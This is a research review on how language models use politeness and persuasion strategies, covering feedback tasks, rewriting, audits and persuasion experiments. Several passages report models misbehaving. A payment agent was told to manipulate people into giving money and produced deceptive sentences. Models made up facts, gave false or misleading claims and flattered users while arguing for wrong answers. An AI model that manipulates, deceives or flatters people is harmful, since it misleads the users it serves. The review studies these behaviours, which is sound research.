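Once researchers have a list of strategies and a way to code them, they can describe what language models write. In a set scenario, they give the writer a situation and change one feature at a time, such as how bad a poem is or who will receive a message. In an audit, they collect a model's replies across many ordinary uses and count the strategies that appear. Both methods give evidence about presence. Set scenarios can also give some evidence about fit, because researchers can check whether the writing changes when the situation does. Neither method measures whether a reader changed their mind.

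### Feedback on a bad poem

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins used scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on their own performance. For example, Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. The scenario states Karen's real opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and her goal, which is to be informative, to make Jenny feel good, or both. A fourth version leaves the goal out. Thirteen kinds of performance, four ratings and four versions of the goal make 208 scenarios. Criticism threatens Jenny's face just as a request would, so the politeness strategies used for requests also apply here.

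In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, each combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Zhao and Hawkins compared the models' choices with people's choices in an earlier study. Most of the larger models matched people fairly well, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.41. The two smallest models scored below 0.2. When the performance deserved 0 hearts and the goal was to be both kind and informative, people preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". Llama 3.3, the open model that matched people's choices best, did the same.

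People's answers to a scenario varied, while a model usually gave the same answer every time. Zhao and Hawkins also report that models sometimes softened bad news even when the goal was purely to inform. Support for this second finding depends on the statistic used. For Llama 3.3, the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the percentages, was lower for the informative goal (0.70) than for the goal of making someone feel good (0.88), but the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was higher (0.77 against 0.58).

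In the second experiment, 156 people wrote 624 replies in their own words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 wrote another 624, with instructions to keep them as short as possible. A separate group of 156 evaluators chose between a human reply and a model reply to the same scenario. They preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials overall, 72% when the goal was to be informative and 58% when the scenario gave no goal.

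The evaluators also compared replies written for the scenario's goal with replies written for a different goal. They chose the matching reply 75% of the time when a model had written both, and 66% of the time when people had. This is good evidence that the models adjusted to the goal in a way readers could recognise, but weaker evidence that they adjusted more than people did. Both model replies in a pair came from the same model, but the human replies must have come from two different people, because nobody wrote about the same performance twice. Differences between the two writers could have hidden some of the adjustment people made.

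### Hedging where people give praise

Zhao and Hawkins then had two models label the politeness strategies in all the replies, and corrected the labels by hand. As the ratings rose, people used more positive politeness, such as compliments, and less negative politeness, such as hedging. The models also gave more compliments for better performances, but kept hedging. When asked to be informative about a poem rated 2 hearts, one person called it "pretty good", while a model said there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places". Zhao and Hawkins worry that performers would take hedged praise for disapproval, but did not test whether they would.

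Overall, people and models differed little in the strategies they used. Zhao and Hawkins measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence (explained later in this section), which is 0 when two sets of labels contain the same mix of strategies. The divergence between people and models was 0.023, while chance alone would produce about 0.006. But the labels that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave to the same replies diverged by 0.045. The choice of coder therefore affected the measured mix of strategies more than whether a person or a model wrote the replies, so the finding depends heavily on the researchers' corrections.

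The mix of strategies also doesn't explain why evaluators preferred the models' replies. The divergence between preferred and rejected replies was only 0.008 and was not statistically significant. A program trained to sort the replies could tell models' replies from people's 83% of the time, but preferred replies from rejected ones only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that evaluators paid little attention to the ratings and goals and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

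Detail may also have helped. One person wrote "You are talented" about a poem worth 0 hearts and recommended more effort. A model praised the effort and said that the "rhythm and flow" needed work. Nothing in the scenario mentions rhythm, so the model made up this fault. An evaluator who had never seen the poem would have no reason to object, but a real Jenny might.

### Rewriting texts to be more or less persuasive

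Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked models directly for persuasive language in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They took short texts from sources such as propaganda, clickbait, election debates and appeals for donations, and had GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrite each text to sound either more or less persuasive. Three people read each of the 2,697 pairs and judged which text used more persuasive language, and by how much. These readers judged only the style of the writing, and the researchers did not ask them whether it had persuaded them.

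The readers' judgements matched the instruction well when it was to weaken the language, but less well when it was to strengthen it. For comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, the match was no better than chance. This may be because the texts were already persuasive, which leaves more to remove than to add.

Pauli and colleagues used the readers' judgements to train a program that scores new pairs, and compared five models on 200 more texts. All five could strengthen and weaken persuasive language on request. When asked only to paraphrase, they tended to weaken it. Again, the choice of texts matters, because a clickbait headline will probably lose some of its force in any paraphrase, while the same models might not weaken a plain text at all.

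The role in the prompt could reverse this tendency. Llama 3 tended to make texts more persuasive when the prompt told it that it was a tabloid journalist or an extreme right-wing politician, even though it was only asked to paraphrase them. A claim about how persuasively a model writes "by default" is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt.

### The same request to a man and a woman

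In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their strategies with the recipient's gender. They gave 13 models pairs of prompts that differed only in that gender, such as requests for a message persuading a female or male coworker to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o compared the two messages on 19 categories, including Aristotle's three appeals, Cialdini's six principles, and tones such as "direct" and "polite". It judged every pair in both orders, because a model judge may favour whichever text comes first.

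Across the models, messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, while messages to men tended to be more direct and to appeal more to logic. In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that learning a language could be "a game-changer for our careers", and to a sister that it would be a chance to spend quality time together.

This is evidence of poor fit. Politeness theory gives reasons to write differently to a close friend, to a manager, or to someone who faces a larger imposition, but a coworker's gender is not evidence of any of these. GPT-4o, the judge, could identify the recipient's gender from a greeting such as "Hey bro", so its own stereotypes could have widened the gap. Pauli and colleagues ran several checks on the judge, including comparisons with other evaluation methods.

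They also varied whether the sender's stated reason was real. One prompt asked for an invitation to go hiking "because" the user wanted to spend time with a friend, and the paired prompt used "pretending that" instead. Some models wrote much the same message either way. Overall, though, messages with a pretended reason were more emotional and playful, and less formal, than those with a real one. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the requests that involved pretending.

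### An audit of everyday conversations

In all of these scenarios, the researchers asked for feedback or persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues studied how often models engage in what they call "spontaneous persuasion", which means using persuasion strategies without being asked to.

They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of complicated subjects. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, which the simulated user asked to start a conversation with one of five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. The simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The model had either a minimal prompt or one that told it to be persuasive. They ran one conversation for each combination of question, style, model and prompt, or 6,000 in total.

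Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled up to three "techniques" in each reply, from a list of 40. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies. For comparison, it found at least one in 63.4% of 372 comments that the researchers collected from the most upvoted on the original Reddit posts. The table shows the shares for some of the techniques. Figures marked "about" come from adding or subtracting the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

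| Technique | What the writer does | Models, minimal prompt | Reddit comments | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Explains the reasoning behind a point | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing | Presents the facts in a particular light | 34.3% | about 5% | about 53% |
| Reflective thinking | Asks questions that lead the user to work out their own reasons | about 21% | about 3% | 3.7% |
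| Encouragement | Tells the user that they are doing well or can succeed | 19.6% | about 10% | Not reported |

The mix of strategies varied greatly by topic. Logical appeals appeared in 76% to 82% of replies about marketing, politics and explanations, but in about 40% of mental health replies, assuming each topic supplied the same number of replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the mental health replies, and compliments and positive emotional appeals were also more common than in the other topics. This looks like some adjustment to the situation, since a person who can't sleep for worry may want more than an explanation. But Poungpeth and colleagues point out that encouragement could also validate harmful beliefs or make users rely too much on the model.

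The user's style mattered much less. Logical appeal was the most common technique whether the user was venting or asking for facts, although models gave more compliments to users who told personal stories. Compared with the average, Claude Sonnet 4 used the most logic and evidence, and Qwen3 used more positive emotion and affirmation.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes

Poungpeth and colleagues also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each model's whole mix of techniques with the mix in the Reddit comments. To calculate it, a researcher first turns each set of labels into shares that add up to 1. Let P be the share of a technique in the human comments, Q its share in the model's replies, and M the average of P and Q. Then:

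divergence = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

Each sum covers all the techniques. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no techniques in common. Roughly, it measures how much a single label would help someone guess whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Suppose there are only two techniques. People use emotion 75% of the time and logic 25%, while a model uses emotion 25% of the time and logic 75%. M is then 0.5 for both techniques. The first sum is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), which is 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19. The second sum is the same, so the divergence is 0.19.

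In the audit, divergence from the Reddit comments ranged from 0.15 for Qwen3 to 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 0.19. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 was closest to people. But they also report cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the most common techniques. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly closer than Qwen3 (0.822 against 0.815), so the order of the top two is uncertain.

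A single number also doesn't show which techniques differ or whether the difference is good or bad. Threats, for example, appeared only in the human comments, so a model that occasionally made threats would diverge less from them.

### When an explanation counts as persuasion

The audit's finding that almost every reply contains a persuasion technique depends on a very broad definition of a technique. In one example of correct labeling from the instructions to Gemini, a user asks why some ways of quitting smoking work, and the reply explains that nicotine patches reduce cravings by delivering a lower dose. The reply is labeled a "logical appeal" because it explains the point step by step. By this standard, almost any answer to a question about how something works uses a persuasion technique. Logical appeals were most common in the one forum, out of four, that exists for such explanations.

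A label for "explains the reasoning" doesn't distinguish an attempt to influence a decision from an answer to a question. An explanation can persuade, as when someone learns how patches work and decides to try them, but Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Gemini also applied many labels that neither human coder had chosen, which is another reason not to take the total too literally.

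A narrower audit could count only replies that recommend something the user hadn't asked about, or that give only one side of a disputed issue. These replies would be closer to what worries most people about unprompted persuasion by an assistant, but the existing labels don't separate them from ordinary explanations.

### Reply length

The breadth of the list can't by itself explain why models scored higher than Reddit users, since Gemini applied the same list to both. Length could explain much of the gap. Of the Reddit comments, 36.6% contained no technique. If models used techniques at the same rate per word but wrote three times as much, each reply would be like three comments joined together, and the chance that it contained no technique would be 0.366³, or about 5%. At eight times the length, 99.97% of replies would contain at least one technique, which is almost exactly what the audit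 found.

This calculation is only an illustration, because techniques don't occur independently. But the audit compares shares of replies without adjusting for length, so it can't show that models persuade more per sentence than people do.

Length is a poorer explanation for the different mix of techniques. If the models' replies had differed only in being longer, they should also have contained more appeals to negative emotion and more personal testimony, but these were 10.3 and 7.8 percentage points more common in the Reddit comments. With a limit of three labels, some of these techniques may have gone unrecorded in longer replies.

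Texts of similar length allow a fairer comparison. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models. The models' essays had only about 13% more sentences than the experts'. They averaged 7.1 lists of three parallel items ("parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded"), against 3.7 in the experts' essays, and had fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. So models have distinctive habits that length can't explain, but these are habits of style, and few would appear on a list of persuasion strategies.

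Bakhshi also found that models used twice as much "performed hesitancy" as human writers, meaning language that sounds uncertain without saying what the doubt is based on. This resembles the excess hedging that Zhao and Hawkins found. However, only the models had instructions to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks these instructions made performed hesitancy rarer, but they could equally have made it more common. A model did the coding, and Bakhshi did not formally test it against human coders.

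### Popular comments as the human baseline

Upvotes show that readers liked a comment, perhaps because it was funny or they already agreed with it. The Reddit users and the models also responded to different wording. One of the political posts was an angry headline about Jared Kushner and COVID-19 testing, which the researchers turned into a question about whether Kushner had really abandoned a national testing plan. The rewording gave the models more reason to discuss the evidence and less reason to express outrage, so it could explain some of the difference between the commenters' emotion and the models' logic.

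Comments that changed somebody's mind would be a better baseline for persuasion. On ChangeMyView, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a comment that changes it. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) compared such comments with counter-arguments by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all older models. The study used software to detect nine "social dimensions", such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust and pointing out similarities. It gave labels on long texts less weight, because longer texts are more likely to receive any label.

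Nearly every model text expressed trust, often by starting with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but trust was the second rarest dimension in the comments that had changed minds. Every model text had at least one of the nine dimensions, while about 23% of the human comments had none. This comparison supports the audit's finding that models put more into each reply, and it uses a better baseline and makes some allowance for length.

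In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers predicted that the model's argument was more likely than the human comment to change the poster's view. The posters themselves never saw the models' arguments, and they had already said that the human comments changed their minds.

### Simulated users and scripted replies

A model played the user in all of the audit's conversations. It worked from a one-line description of how that user tends to respond, and it decided when the user had received enough information. Real people often give up halfway or change the subject, and they differ from one another in more ways than one line can convey. The audit found that the user's style made little difference, but this may be partly because the simulated users were so similar.

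The minimal prompt gave the audited models the conversation so far and asked for "the next response AI would make". Each model was in effect writing a line for a character called AI, which may differ from how it would answer a user directly. Poungpeth and colleagues checked whether the replies were realistic, and chose a way of prompting that produced more bullet points, longer replies and more formal or polite language. Chatbots often write like this, but choosing a prompt partly for its longer replies also leaves more room for persuasion techniques.

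The instruction to persuade has a similar complication. The prompt included an instruction to convince the user that the model's answer was correct, along with a description of the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and a request for clarity. An expert explainer would probably use more logical appeals even without trying to persuade. The fall in reflective thinking, from about 21% of replies to 3.7%, is harder to attribute to the wording about expertise and clarity. A model instructed to persuade has less reason to ask what the user thinks.

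### How the task changes the mix

A model's choice of persuasion strategies depends on what it is trying to persuade people to do. Fan and colleagues built three persuasive agents, which talked to real people. One raised money for Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated cause, and one recommended hotels in New York. The agents ran on GPT-4o according to the paper's main text and GPT-4.1 according to its appendix, but neither suggests that the model differed between tasks. GPT-4o labelled each of the agents' sentences using the same list of strategies as the audit, grouped into broader families. The table gives the share of each agent's sentences in the main families.

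| Family of strategies | Donation | Payment for no cause | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as evidence and logic | 10.2% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Credibility | 8.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Relationship | 7.8% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Emotion | 7.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Information bias, such as framing | 2.7% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Scarcity | under 0.1% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| No strategy | 52.1% | 47.9% | 31.3% |

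The donation agent could describe a real charity and cite its record. The payment agent had no charitable cause to support with evidence, so it relied more on building a relationship and on slanted information. It was also the only agent with sentences labelled as deception (35 of 3,610).

Scarcity appeals were common in the hotel task partly because the researchers set out to encourage them. They gave the hotels that the agent was supposed to promote very few available rooms, and the prompt allowed the agent to mention availability. The 15% therefore shows that the agent used an argument the researchers had provided.

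The payment agent used scarcity in 230 sentences, although nothing in the task was in short supply. The donation agent used it in two sentences, with the same limit of ten rounds of conversation. The difference probably came from their prompts. The payment agent was instructed to "manipulate" the person into handing over money as soon as possible, while the donation agent was instructed to raise funds for the charity's mission. Because both the tasks and the prompts differed, the counts don't show how much each contributed.

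These shares can't be compared directly with the audit's, which count whole replies. About half of the donation agent's sentences contained no strategy, even though its only purpose was to persuade.

Assessors would conclude that a model hardly ever uses scarcity if they tested it only on charity appeals, but that scarcity is among the strategies it uses most if they tested it only on hotel bookings.

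## Experiments that assign the strategy

To find out which strategies change people's minds, researchers assign strategies to readers at random and compare what the readers think or do afterwards. Counting the strategies in a model's messages can't show their effect on readers.

Communication researchers have run experiments that assign the persuasion strategy for decades, using messages written by people. Thirty meta-analyses, which pool earlier experiments, each cover one choice in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the opposing side. Together they include 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The difference in persuasiveness between the two options was usually small, with a median correlation of 0.10. With an effect of that size, if 30 in 100 people agreed after reading the weaker version of a message, about 38 would agree after reading the stronger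 one.

The effects varied widely from study to study. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study will probably fall, and here it typically ran from −0.16 to 0.37. If 30 in 100 people agreed after one version of a message, anywhere from about 19 to 65 might agree after the other. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included effects in both directions, so the option that is better on average will sometimes do worse. Specifying the circumstances hardly made the effects more predictable. In print, for example, stories were slightly more persuasive than other formats on average (0.055), but the interval extended down to −0.127.

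These figures compare one message with another, so they don't mean that persuasive messages have little effect. Two versions of an appeal can both work very well and have nearly the same effect.

Most of the experiments used a single message for each strategy, so a result attributed to storytelling may be due to the particular story used. A language model can write a new message for every participant, which largely removes this problem, although the messages still share the tendencies of the model that wrote them.

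### Eight prompts for political arguments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on strategies in models' messages. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

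The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each persuasive conversation. The examples in the table are invented, and in each one the model argues for free local buses.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | What the model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | Gives figures on fares, passengers and costs |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing | Asks how the participant gets to work, then makes its case |
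| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | Describes a teenager who turned down a job because of the bus fare |
| Norms | Show that others agree, especially similar or important people | Mentions that most commuters support the idea |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the participant's own moral values | Tells someone who values self-reliance that free buses get people into work |
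| Debate | Combine rhetorical elements found in UK parliamentary debates | Answers a likely objection before the participant raises it |
| Mega | Use any or none of the strategies above | Asks about the participant's commute, then gives figures |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | Whatever the model chooses |

A conversation moved people 8.34 points further than the control condition with the plain prompt, and 10.60 points further with the information prompt. In a direct comparison, the information prompt beat the plain prompt by 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

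Switching to the best prompt added 2.29 points, much less than the gain from having a persuasive conversation at all. That is still a 27% increase, and changing a prompt takes almost no effort.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

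Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the true value could be anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38), and this slope was estimated more precisely than the correlation.

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a model prompted to present evidence may also write longer or more confident messages. Adding one claim to a message therefore won't necessarily move its reader by 0.30 points.

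Another part of the study suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would move a participant, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. Each claim may matter more in those models' conversations than the 0.30-point average implies, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something other than the number of claims.

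### More claims, and more false ones

The models' claims were less accurate when the prompt asked for information. GPT-4o with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

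Participants may still have heard more true claims when the model was given the information prompt. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt, roughly 16 true and 10 false. It made fewer than 10 with the other prompts, at most 8 true and 2 false.

To test whether the false claims persuaded people, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. This didn't significantly change how persuasive it was (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model had largely not followed the prompt or had already been making things up. Either way, the test could hardly have detected an effect of false claims. A comparison of all the conditions in the study gives better evidence: conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted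 for the total number of claims. The false claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

### A prompt is not a strategy

The instruction to make things up shows the main difficulty with these experiments, which is that researchers assign the prompt but not the message the model writes. Random assignment gives good evidence about which prompt works best, which may be all a campaign needs to know, but weaker evidence about which strategy works best.

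Storytelling did less well than information. Stories may persuade people less than facts do, the model may have told its stories badly, or stories may work less well when a machine tells them. The prompt asked for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, and the consent form told participants that they might be talking to an AI.

Deep canvassing and moral reframing may have had similar problems. In deep canvassing, the model listens first and argues later, but conversations were limited to ten turns and participants could leave after two, so some may have left before hearing much of an argument. Moral reframing depends on knowing what the participant values. Unless the researchers gave the model details about the participant, it had to guess these values or use up turns asking. Hackenburg and colleagues accordingly qualify their conclusion about these strategies with "at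 least as implemented by current AI".

Messages written from the plain prompt also use persuasion strategies. In the audit of everyday conversations, models told to persuade used logical appeals in most of their replies. So the experiment compares each assigned strategy with a model's usual mix of strategies, which probably already includes a good deal of information.

A prompt can also change several things at once. Suppose that the model tells a story in 20 of 100 conversations with the plain prompt and in 60 of 100 with the storytelling prompt, and that a story moves a participant by 3 points. The additional stories raise the average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. Now suppose that the storytelling prompt also leads the model to make six fewer claims, and that each claim is worth 0.3 points. This lowers the average by 1.8 points. The storytelling prompt therefore does 0.6 points worse than the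 plain one, even though every story helped. (Apart from the 0.3, which is borrowed from the slope above, these numbers are invented.)

If researchers coded the conversations, they would see both the extra stories and the missing claims. They could then write a storytelling prompt that kept the number of claims the same. Without coding, they would probably conclude that stories don't work.

The same prompt can also have different effects on different models. In later experiments, information prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less so. Differences in how the models carried out the instruction would explain this result more easily than the facts alone.

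### Checking what the model wrote

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did examine the text that their model produced. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on political topics in schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways (those with neutral views were assigned a direction):

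- **Generic message:** the model wrote one message without knowing anything about the participant.
- **Microtargeted message:** the model wrote one message using the participant's demographic details and political views.
- **Direct persuasion:** the model argued its case in a conversation of six turns.
- **Motivational interviewing:** the model spent six turns asking questions, so that participants might find reasons to change their minds in their own beliefs and experience.

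Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase in this order. According to theories of customisation, a message works better when it suits its reader. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who think harder about good arguments change their minds for longer. A conversation should make them think harder than a single message does.

The results didn't match the prediction. The approaches mostly moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and none was clearly the most effective. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

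To check that the four approaches differed, the researchers turned everything the model had written to each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the lists on a map where similar texts lie close together. The texts formed a separate cluster for each approach. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and they mapped the summaries in the same way. The summaries from the four approaches overlapped, apart from the expected difference between liberal and conservative arguments. So the approaches differed in presentation while making much the same arguments, as the researchers had intended.

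This check is much better than assuming that the model followed its prompt, but it doesn't identify how the messages differed. Two groups of texts can form separate clusters because one is longer or more formal. A coder could record whether the microtargeted messages actually appealed to the participant's job, religion or family, and how often. If they rarely did, the experiment would provide little evidence about customisation.

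Argyle and colleagues' experiments could reliably detect differences between approaches of about 1.5 to 2 points, but not much smaller ones. Their result on customisation is therefore compatible with that of the Levers study, which used a far larger sample and found that giving models information about the participant raised persuasion by 0.43 points.

The studies disagree about whether conversation persuades more than a single message. In the Levers study, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points. Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect differences that large, but found none. The two studies used different models, countries and issues, and may also have differed in how much information their conversations contained relative to their single messages. Counting the claims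 in both formats would help show whether the conversation itself mattered or only how much the model said.

### Getting people to sign and donate

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, whereas all the experiments above measured opinions or stated voting intentions. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address and completed the form.

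A persuasive conversation raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation raised the share of the bonus they donated by 4.9 percentage points, or about £0.08 per participant.

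The second experiment assigned eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
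| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the participant imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

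Information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition, but it increased signatures the least. Similarly, in the first experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection from 200 other prompts, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively).

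Information did get people to act, with a large rise of 16.2 points. The strategies differed fairly little. There is good evidence that they were not all equally effective (p = 0.002), but with 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of one or two points between neighbours in the table could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. The correlation between the rise in support and the rise in signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The information prompt's poor results on signing in both experiments are more convincing evidence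 than the correlations.

The difference may depend on how much room people had to change. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Facts can persuade someone who disagrees, but a person who already supports the cause may just need a prompt to act. Likewise, if the clinic worker's colleague already thinks that everyone should take a turn at weekends, asking whether they are free on the 14th will probably achieve more than another argument for fairness. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the petition results, so it needs its own test.

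Signing a petition is also easy, and the form appeared right after the conversation. Planning when and where to act might help more with an action people have to remember to take next week. The researchers paid the participants, and few people outside a study would spend seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

### What participants' answers can establish

Researchers often ask participants afterwards what they noticed or felt, and use the answers as a "manipulation check", a test of whether the experiment changed what it was supposed to change. Daniel O'Keefe argues that messages should be defined by their content. On that view, the answers are evidence about the reader's state of mind, not about whether the message contained a strategy.

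After the petition experiment, participants rated how strongly they had felt the state that each strategy was meant to produce, such as emotion or a sense of commitment. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own state. These ratings are good evidence that the prompts led to different experiences, but they don't show what the model wrote to produce them, or that the people who felt more committed were the ones who signed.

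Timing is another problem, because participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign. Signing itself may have made some of them feel committed. Convinced participants may also have rated everything highly, as noted earlier. In their later contests between models and professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to use one strategy, information about the impact of donations. Participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven states and strategies they were asked about, with the largest gap for making plans.

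Coding the text and asking participants are more useful together than separately. Suppose that a storytelling prompt has little effect on attitudes, and that the researchers know both whether the conversations contained stories and whether participants felt absorbed in them:

| Did the model tell stories? | Did participants feel absorbed? | Likely reading of the weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model ignored the prompt, so the strategy is untested |
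| Yes | No | The stories were dull, or people don't get absorbed in a machine's stories |
| Yes | Yes | Absorbing stories don't change many minds on this issue |
| No | Yes | Something else in the conversation held their attention, or the coder missed the stories |

Researchers could separate the two explanations in the second row by having the model deliver some stories written by a skilled writer. If those stories persuaded people and the model's own didn't, the problem would be how the model writes stories. It would also help to try several wordings of the storytelling prompt, because a single prompt may be badly written.

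Coding can show which participants assigned to the storytelling prompt actually heard a story. Comparing them with those who didn't can mislead, because nobody assigned people to those two groups at random. The model may have told stories mainly to participants who mentioned their families, and those participants may have been easier to persuade from the start.

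## Observed strategies and who is persuaded

Some researchers let persuaders choose their own strategies, record who changed their mind, and check which strategies the successful conversations contained. This can reveal strategies that nobody thought to assign. But persuaders react to the people they are talking to, so a strategy's link to success or failure may partly reflect whom it was used on, as with "please" and guilt appeals.

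Most of these studies randomise something, such as whether a participant talks to a person or a model. That gives good evidence about how people and models differ in persuasiveness, but not about the effects of the strategies they happened to use.

### Arguing about questions with known answers

In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. One was whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when the ice floating in it melts (it won't). Each participant then received advice on five of the questions and answered them again. The adviser had to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and succeeded if the participant ended up choosing it. GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

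The third experiment randomly replaced some conversations with a message that only named an answer. On the last question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. Conversations succeeded 42% of the time and the short messages 17%, so the conversations did more to persuade people than just tell them which answer an AI recommended. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of conversations and human persuaders in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the participant had agreed from the start.

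GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,563 conversations with 14 categories. Four describe the participant's behaviour, such as disagreeing or asking probing questions, one records whether the persuader gave in, and the other nine are strategies.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Grants that the participant's view is understandable, then corrects it | 57.2% | 25.1% |
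| False statements | Makes up facts or reasons badly | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| Mathematics | Calculates or argues step by step with quantities | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Misleading statements | Misleads without stating a falsehood, for example by leaving something out | 36.6% | 24.6% |
| Flattery | Praises the participant's intelligence or reasoning | 32.7% | 3.4% |
| Principle | Cites a scientific or logical principle | 31.0% | 8.1% |
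| Analogy | Compares the problem with something from another field | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Personal engagement | Asks about the participant's experiences or hobbies | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| Authority | Cites experts, research or institutions | 6.5% | 5.9% |

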